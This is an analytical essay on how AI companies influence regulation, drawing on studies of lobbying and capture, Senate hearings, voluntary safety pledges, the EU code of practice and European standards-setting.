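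| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warnings that regulation would cost the United States its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding for university labs |
| Information management | 9 | Silence about the contents of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to famous chief executives |
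| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

These figures count the interviews in which a channel was raised as important, not how much it changed policy. The table may have prompted some answers, but interviewees did not simply agree to everything on it, since only one mentioned flooding officials with information and only one mentioned deliberate obstruction of procedures. A bigger gap is that Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, the people who know best what the companies ask for.

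Companies can set the agenda by getting officials to discuss one question instead of another. Interviewees said companies pressed for rules on particular uses of AI, which would put the duties on the businesses that deploy a model rather than on its developer. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which officials may then treat as the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about engineering details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Regulators need technical detail, but they can't always tell when a company is using it to steer them.

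Wei and colleagues cite campaign groups' figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Industry also accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that high-level members of the European Commission registered that year. The figures measure access, not what anyone asked for, which matters because, according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

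Companies can control what outsiders know by withholding information. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and several interviewees complained of similar secrecy elsewhere. Companies can also publicise the most appealing uses of their products and leave out the rest. The former staffer recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer. An official without independent expertise cannot tell the two apart, and so has to accept or reject everything the witnesses say.

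Companies can usually influence research without paying for a particular conclusion. Many university labs cannot afford the computing power to study large models, so they work with companies, often on questions that the companies find useful. A company can also look for academics who already agree with it and offer them grants, professorships and seats on advisory boards. This support makes those academics more prominent, even if nobody changes their mind. Foundations can likewise make critics of the industry more prominent by funding them.

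Status and media influence are the vaguest channels. Some executives dismiss experts outside industry as out of date, and politicians who admire these executives may believe them. No interviewee described influence as strong as the cultural capture Kwak describes in finance, in which regulators came to identify with the industry they oversaw. Interviewees disagreed about the press, and some described parts of it as strongly hostile to technology companies.

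Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. A charge of capture would also be hard to prove, because it depends on some account of the public interest, and the experts did not share one. Asked what AI regulation should achieve, they named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

### Looking for influence in the news

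Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), expanded the list to 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Reuters published 75 of the articles around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, and the researchers collected the other 25 themselves. In the Reuters articles, the average rose from about two instances per article around the first two summits to about three around Paris. The most frequent justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

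Their main addition to the earlier list is "elusion of law", in which a company ignores privacy, copyright, labour or competition rules or interprets them very loosely. This can shape policy if regulators get used to not enforcing a rule, but a firm that breaks copyright law and loses in court has not captured anyone. The same is true of a firm that exaggerates what its product can do, which is another of the 27 mechanisms.

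The totals also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read and who labelled them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they had collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and agreed on final labels. One annotator had classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government, and the pair dropped that label. Birhane and colleagues present the work as descriptive and do not claim that any mechanism caused a policy.

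They also summarise earlier research on the press. One analysis of 1,000 articles about AI found no civil society voices among the 25 most-quoted people and organisations. In another, on the New York Times, technology company representatives supplied 67% of the quotations and civil society 6%. A minister who learns about AI mainly from newspapers will therefore hear far more from the companies than from their critics, though some gap is unavoidable because reporters on any industry quote the firms that make the news.

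### What US senators heard

Parliamentary hearings show more directly what companies tell politicians and what politicians say themselves. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses testified, and the recordings total 15 hours.

Leach first sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. Leach's memos during this work focused on what understandings of AI the participants shared. To interpret the material, Leach drew on Steven Lukes's argument that power can work by shaping what people believe is in their interest, and on Langdon Winner's argument that common ideas about progress can hide the political choices built into a technology.

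The analysis found three shared assumptions. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the first hearing that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not do such things. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. The second assumption was that nobody can stop the development of AI. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies build technology with American values and that heavy regulation would weaken the country against its rivals.

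In Leach's account, industry put these ideas forward and senators took them up, but the order of the quotations does not always fit. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, said the same at the third. Senator Chris Coons contrasted Chinese AI with open societies at the first hearing, while the executive whom Leach quotes warning against the Chinese model of regulation testified at the fifth. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies earlier, from newspapers, or from decades of American talk about technology, and the transcripts cannot show which.

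Leach also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and counts ten of 16 as industry. The study's appendix lists all 21 witnesses and labels eight of them (38%) as industry only. Adding three labeled as both industry and another category, and two former industry employees, raises the share to 62%. Even the eight had different interests, since they included Microsoft and OpenAI but also three small deepfake detection firms, which might gain customers from stricter rules.

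Another weakness is that one person selected the passages, named the themes and judged who was echoing whom, using theories that lead a reader to expect hidden power. The low initial agreement between Birhane's annotators suggests that a second reader might have coded the same testimony quite differently. Even if many readers had agreed, that would show only that witnesses and senators said similar things. Showing that the companies influenced the senators would require some record of what the senators believed beforehand, or a comparison with senators who had not heard the companies.

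The senators also went further than these assumptions suggest. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. Altman had recommended licences at the first hearing, and many critics took that as a sign that OpenAI wanted rules its competitors could not afford to follow.

### Safety as a vehicle for capture

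Critics accuse companies of using AI safety for their own ends in two different ways. One accusation is that large developers encourage strict safety rules to keep out smaller rivals, which implies that they will support binding safety laws. The other is that they use voluntary safety work to persuade governments that strict rules are unnecessary, which implies that they will resist such laws.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, focuses mostly on the first. He supports caution because powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and because AI has a few dominant firms and highly technical rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies an older theory called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the bans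 increased their illegal sales. In the AI version, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists, and large developers are the bootleggers who profit from the rules the advocates win.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make the second accusation. Both worked at a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, so this is criticism from inside the field. Their best example concerns evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. The argument has four steps:

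1. A company promises that if tests show a model has reached a certain level of ability, it will add certain safeguards.
2. It describes the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise.
3. When lawmakers propose binding rules, it says that the science of testing is too young for them.
4. Governments and companies then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary promise look more credible and gives lawmakers a reason to wait.

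Yew and Judge quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, on SB 1047, a Californian bill about catastrophic risks from AI. Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In principle, a company can hold this view and still rely on its own tests, because a test can be good enough for an internal decision and too unreliable for a court. But a company that does both gets credit for testing and faces no penalty if the tests fail.

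Companies can also cite privacy tools as a reason to limit inspection. During the drafting of the EU's AI Act, Google told officials that prioritising privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets. The technical conflict is real, but the argument also favoured less inspection. Google also asked for an exemption for open-source software, and the final law contains one, with exceptions for uses such as high-risk systems. Nonprofits including Creative Commons had also pressed for lighter rules on open-source developers, so Google's request may have made little difference.

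California's SB 1047 is a good test of the two accusations. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. In its final form it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly every small competitor. If large developers wanted safety law as a barrier to entry, they could have accepted a version of the bill and asked for a lower threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it instead, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

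Other evidence counts against the first accusation. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three pointed out that training runs costing a billion dollars already keep most rivals out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of capture, yet it concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against rivals in recent decades. It gives more weight to the risk from other groups with something to lose from AI, such as lawyers, universities and the health care industry.

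The second accusation fits the companies' behaviour better, but it can become impossible to refute. A critic can call a company's opposition to a law self-interest, its support an attempt to control the law, and its voluntary policy an attempt to prevent one. Yew and Judge partly avoid this problem by looking at specific statements about specific bills. They also say that the safety techniques may work. They object that governments assess these techniques only for the protection they offer and overlook how they help the company's legal position.

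Opponents of binding rules can argue against them without mentioning safety. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a fast and aggressive attack that portrays AI regulation as hostile to innovation and needlessly bureaucratic. It also describes a complete reversal in the US federal stance and a growing reluctance to regulate in the EU. Like Bletchley, the Paris and New Delhi summits produced no binding duties, though they paid less attention to existential risk. Governments that do not want to bind companies can evidently justify this in terms of either safety or innovation.

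None of this settles whether the safety claims are true. Seat-belt manufacturers profit from the claim that seat belts save lives, which is true. Some of the strongest warnings about AI also came from people with no product to sell. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both testified at the second Senate hearing, signed a 2023 letter calling on AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, which would have hurt the leading developers. The companies' argument about immature tests may also be right, even though it suits them. In both cases, the speaker's interest is a good reason to ask someone independent, which is why research funding matters so much.

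Companies also accuse each other, and their regulators, of capture. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes businesses that complain of capture to defeat a rule they dislike. Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate complaints are sincere, and include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. During the Bletchley summit, the newsletter Platformer argued in *The case for a little AI regulation* that not every safety rule is capture, and noted that even challengers to the big firms were asking governments to step in.

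Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the danger of capture to argue against most new AI laws. He thinks large technology companies are likely to shape any rules written specially for them, so courts should rely on general law about fraud, negligence and contracts. General law has the advantage that no single industry wrote it. But companies with enough influence over a legislature to distort a new law can also prevent one, and the experts in Wei's interviews thought prevention was the more likely danger.

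### Who defines the words

Karen Hao, a journalist and the author of *Empire of AI* (2025), argues that companies also gain power by controlling what words such as "sovereignty" mean. In political theory, a sovereign state has final authority within its territory, but technology companies apply the word to their products. Yew and Judge note that Amazon's cloud business lists encryption among its "sovereign-by-design" principles and that Microsoft and Google use similar language to sell their services.

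Encryption and local data centres protect customers against many kinds of intrusion, but the CLOUD Act, an American law, can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. In June 2025, an executive of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. A government that accepts the commercial definition of sovereignty may therefore buy "sovereign" services from a company subject to another state's laws.

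The "Dublin Declaration" promised sovereign AI for Europe at a summit where Microsoft's president gave the morning keynote. This fits Hao's argument but does not prove it. European politicians had their own reasons to use a word as vague as "sovereign", which can cover both subsidies for local firms and contracts with foreign ones. A stronger test would check whether official documents adopted the companies' definition after the companies began to promote it.

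### Structural power

A company can also influence a government without asking it for anything. If a state depends on a few firms for tax, jobs or computing, its officials have reason to avoid policies that those firms would dislike. Political scientists call this structural power. In a classic account from the 1970s, Charles Lindblom argued that politicians look after business without being lobbied, because they need a healthy economy to stay in office and business owners decide whether to invest. A finance minister who fears that a large taxpayer will move abroad may drop a proposal before anyone outside the ministry has heard of it.

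This leaves researchers very little evidence to find, because there is no meeting to register and no letter to obtain. Wei and colleagues asked about companies' methods, and Birhane and colleagues counted only explicit threats as economic coercion, so both studies would miss most of this influence. Birhane and colleagues do have a separate label for governments that repeat industry's framing. They also mention that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies.

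Ireland is an unusually clear case of dependence. Two firms paid about 40% of its corporate tax, and corporate tax has recently supplied more than a quarter of all Irish tax revenue, so the two firms probably paid around a tenth of all Irish tax. If they moved half of their taxable profits elsewhere, corporate tax receipts would fall by about 20%.

The Irish government has sometimes acted as the theory predicts. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The government fought the order alongside the company until the EU's highest court ruled against them in 2024. Ministers said they were defending Ireland's right to run its own tax system and its reputation for predictable rules. They may have been sincere, but that reputation is valuable largely because it attracts companies like Apple.

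The evidence from privacy enforcement is more mixed. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission the lead regulator in many large EU cases. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record at the time, but it had not proposed a fine and imposed one only because a board of European data protection authorities told it to. The commission is independent of ministers, so its reluctance may have come from its reading of the law. Ireland also accepted a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals in 2021, despite years of defending its lower rate, which shows that pressure from other governments can outweigh dependence on companies.

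Structural power could explain why the Irish government gave business most of the speaking slots at the Dublin summit, even if no company had lobbied for them. A simpler explanation is that Irish officials believe AI investment is good for the country. To test these explanations, a researcher could compare Ireland's treatment of technology firms with that of a government that has similar beliefs but collects little tax from such firms. Other hosts have also had reasons to please investors. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to publicise €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France.

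A government can become more dependent on AI companies while it waits for better evidence. As the AI industry expands, it employs more people, pays more tax and gains political influence, so by the time officials know which rule they need, they may no longer be able to pass it. Even an honest request to let the science mature can therefore benefit the companies. Dickinson's serious reply is that lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and that agencies are slow to correct bad rules. Whether to act early or wait depends partly on how easily a government could change course later, and a country that relies on two firms for a tenth of its tax would find that harder than most countries would.

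## How companies help write pledges, codes and standards

When a company helps write a rule, there is a text that anyone can examine, whereas structural power leaves researchers little evidence. The table covers three pledges, one code and one set of standards. For each, it briefly states who drafted it, who signed it, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

| Text | Who drafted it | Who signed it | Main requirement | Who checks | After a breach |
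|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No named author | 16 companies at first | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | Mostly the company itself | No stated penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, with help from others | Six companies and the US president | Four layers of controls and audits | Auditors and the company's own board | No stated penalty |
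| Paris Call, November 2026 | No named author | Nine states and nine companies | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | National authorities and outside evaluators, in general terms | No stated penalty |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Independent experts | About two dozen companies at first | Risk assessment, outside evaluation, incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
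| European AI standards | Experts sent by national standards bodies | Nobody; national bodies vote | Technical methods for meeting the AI Act | Often the company itself, then national authorities | Penalties if the product breaks the Act |

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the largest American developers, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, two South Korean firms and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy texts (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). More had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

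Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company policy on how to handle severe risks from its most capable models, and the Seoul text sets out what it should cover:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it.
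3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. It describes what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The last promise is strong, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. A company may also withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The companies promised only to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in outside checks. The text sets no penalties and names no body to receive complaints.

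The text does not name an author either, but much of it restates what companies had already promised. One paragraph lists eight current practices, from red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) to using AI to address the world's greatest challenges. These match, in the same order, the eight subjects of the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. The idea of thresholds tied to safeguards also came from company policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit.

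Politico reported in April 2024 that, after the Bletchley summit, three of four major developers had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to provide. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, the UK government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### What the compliance studies measured

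Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original 16 signatories. By that count, six of the 16 had still not published a framework ten months after the deadline, and they faced no consequences.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

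These low scores don't show that the companies broke their Seoul promises. The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, and they come from a risk management framework whose lead author also worked on the study. Other specialists might have chosen different criteria or weights. The scores are also based only on what a company wrote down, so a firm would score well for a well-written document it ignored and badly for a thin one, even if its staff were careful.

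A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies had already done. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where this hypothetical company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Immature science is a poor excuse for that result, because setting up an audit department doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

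Two of the study's findings bear directly on the Seoul promises. The signatories agreed to publish any change to their approach and their reasons for it, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The signatories also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them, so an outsider cannot tell when a company has broken its limits.

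No comparable study checks what companies did under the Seoul text, but one does for the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original. They applied the indicators to 16 companies, a different 16 from the Seoul group, and searched company documents published up to the end of 2024 with help from an AI search tool. A company got a point only if its own publications showed that it had kept that part of the promise.

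The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17%, and 11 scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has sensible reasons to keep the details private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they criticise the design of the commitments more than the signatories, because the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did.

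The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers. All six were also among the first seven signatories, along with Inflection AI. The commitments may have suited these firms best. Wang and colleagues note that some of the promises made little sense for companies that mostly do not build models. The large developers may also have promised what they were already doing. Without a record of their earlier conduct, nobody can tell how much the pledge changed what they did.

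### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Basu (2026) wrote the next morning, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, that Trump had "extracted" the agreement from the companies.

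By that afternoon, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) had given a different account, tracing the idea to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarised that report and a second one by Politico, which cited five people familiar with the meeting. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The accounts rest on anonymous sources, but two newsrooms reached the same conclusion separately.

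The accord has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

1. The company monitors a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that it does not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
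4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

This is a sensible design. It resembles the layered controls banks use and addresses the lack of internal audit and independent oversight that SaferAI's researchers had found a year earlier. If all six companies carried it out, several would have better governance than they had promised in their own frameworks.

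The weakness is that the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the results may go no further than the company. In Bovens's terms, the board can ask questions and impose consequences, but its members owe their duties to the company. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that, after consulting industry, he would name an official to oversee the agreement. Neither remark gave anyone the power to see an audit.

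Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty or timeline. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a regulator could in principle pursue a company that advertised its compliance and did nothing. The regulator would have to be willing to act against firms whose self-policing the president had just praised.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same phrase. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord is consistent with both views, because it mentions that lawmakers might one day turn its measures into law.

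Zuckerberg's role mattered more because Meta had a stake in the wording. He had distanced the company from calls to slow AI development, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may proceed. Weeks before, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had called Trump about a proposed AI regulator, and that industry would have run both versions under consideration. In August the leading developers had met officials at the White House and come away with a voluntary framework that the government kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy that it was not public.

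Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Nothing links the donation to the accord, and Trump had his own political reasons to want one. When it was signed, midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a poll that month 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

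This is still the clearest known case of a company leader drafting an AI pledge that a head of government then signed. It comes closer to meeting the Carpenter and Moss test for capture than a list of summit guests does, because it shows intent and action by industry. It does not show that policy moved away from the public interest. That would require evidence that the administration would otherwise have adopted something stricter, but Trump had said the same day that he would never stifle the technology.

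### The Paris Call

Six weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting resulted in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is on the French presidency's website. The next day the presidency published a separate charter on AI and child safety, the Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026).

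Accounts of who signed the Paris Call differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same text under another name, lists these signatories:

- **States:** France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Canada, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

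*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies. Compared with the Dutch list, it leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable, since it comes from a government that signed.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies on the original Seoul list, the White House accord and the Paris Call. The system is voluntary, and several other developers signed only the texts that suited them. France had also been selective. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, it stayed out of a September appeal by leaders of more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of advanced AI.

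The published text does not name its drafters. Although it refers to what "today's discussions" had highlighted, the Élysée posted it at 8.35 that evening, so officials had probably settled most of the wording before the meeting began. It is not known what changes the companies asked them to make.

The developers' firmest promise is to build mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing today could argue that this clause doesn't require it to start.

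In other passages, the strength of the commitment depends on the verb. Developers "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards from openly released models, and "recognize the importance" of monitoring and of protecting staff who raise concerns. The governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. They did commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with sharing reports of serious incidents.

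One clause goes further than anything in the Seoul text. It commits all the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The clause has no practical effect in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised a standard.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, said that the declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc's report points to its lack of shared risk limits, and an earlier promise supports that criticism. At Seoul in 2024, more than two dozen governments committed to developing shared risk thresholds for frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. The Paris text, two and a half years later, includes a plan for a common evaluation framework but no thresholds.

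The Paris Call has the advantage of applying the same text to companies and governments, so that each can hold the other to it. Its plan for a public repository of tests and results could also help countries that cannot run their own tests. But a promise about frontier models is an odd fit for some of the corporate signatories. Synthesia makes AI video and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, so a pledge about loss of control requires little of them. Wang and colleagues had warned about this problem in the 2023 commitments, which applied a single list of promises to firms in very different businesses.

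### The EU code of practice

In the EU, companies commented on a text that independent experts wrote. The European Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, and opened the process to nearly 1,000 participants in September 2024. Participants could also attend the meetings of four working groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final version on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

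The Commission also invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German organisation LobbyControl criticised this in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), which draws on interviews with insiders and an analysis of lobbying papers. They said Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI could discuss the drafts directly with the chairs, while civil society groups often had to post questions in an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

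The Commission had announced the workshops from the start and promised to share minutes with the other participants. It explained that developers were the code's main addressees. That is a fair reason to hear them in more detail, since only they could explain whether a proposed test was workable, but a weaker one for meeting them separately, because a rights group that reads the minutes afterwards can't correct a misleading answer during the workshop.

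The experts published their drafts, so outsiders can see what changed. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every developer of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final code names four risks that these developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The change favored industry groups, which had complained that the drafts went beyond the AI Act.

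The order of events does not prove that lobbying caused the change. The Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination also arises from simple ones, so the experts may have had a legal reason for it. Companies also lost some arguments, since the final code still requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models in many cases, and requires reports of serious incidents to the AI Office.

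About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. One advantage of the code over the three pledges is that companies that refuse to sign it must still obey the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, including Meta, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act.

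### The European standards committee

The AI Act leaves even more detail to technical standards. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires risk management, good data and human oversight but gives few numbers or methods. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply them, and their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work.

National standards bodies nominate experts, who draft a standard in working groups and try to reach consensus. The national bodies then collect comments in a public enquiry, the experts revise the text, and the national bodies vote. Only then can the Commission list the standard in the Official Journal. A company has no vote at the European level, but an employee who helped write the draft may also comment on it through a national committee and help that committee decide how to vote.

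In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory sorted 143 members of the committee by the organisation they worked for and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The 55% figure should be read with care, because consultants may work for clients of any kind and a small German manufacturer has different interests from Microsoft. Membership is also a poor measure of who did the writing. An engineer whose employer pays for two days a week on a standard will shape it more than a volunteer who reads the draft at night, so the imbalance in working time may be larger than the imbalance in seats.

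CEN and CENELEC base their legitimacy on their procedures. National bodies must open their committees to all interested parties, experts must seek consensus, and EU law provides for organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to take part. The EU has also tried to limit corporate votes at ETSI, a third European standards organisation, where companies are members in their own right. Since 2022, EU law has allowed only national bodies to make decisions on standards that the Commission requests.

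These safeguards work better for standards on plugs and machinery than for standards that affect people's rights. An engineer can measure whether a casing gets too hot, but a standard on AI risk management has to help a company decide how much danger to people's health or fundamental rights is acceptable, and technical skill gives an expert no special authority on that. If a method ignores the people an AI system rejects for a job, those people are also more likely than companies to notice.

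The process has also been slow. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the first did not reach public enquiry until that October. In November 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Delay in a committee where companies hold most of the seats therefore gave companies more time. The delay may not have been deliberate, since experts from more than 30 countries take a long time to reach consensus even when all of them are trying.

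### When company drafting works

Defenders of company drafting argue that developers have knowledge the rules need. Developers know which tests a model can pass by accident and which safeguards users can get around, and a rule written without them may require something useless. SaferAI's scores allow a rough check of this argument. Company expertise should count most in the analysis of AI risks, where outsiders have little experience. Yet a company that combined the best practices of all twelve developers would score only 39% there, against 75% in governance, where anyone can borrow practices from banks and airlines. Either the science is still too young or the companies have not written down what they know, and in both cases their expertise has produced less than defenders assume.

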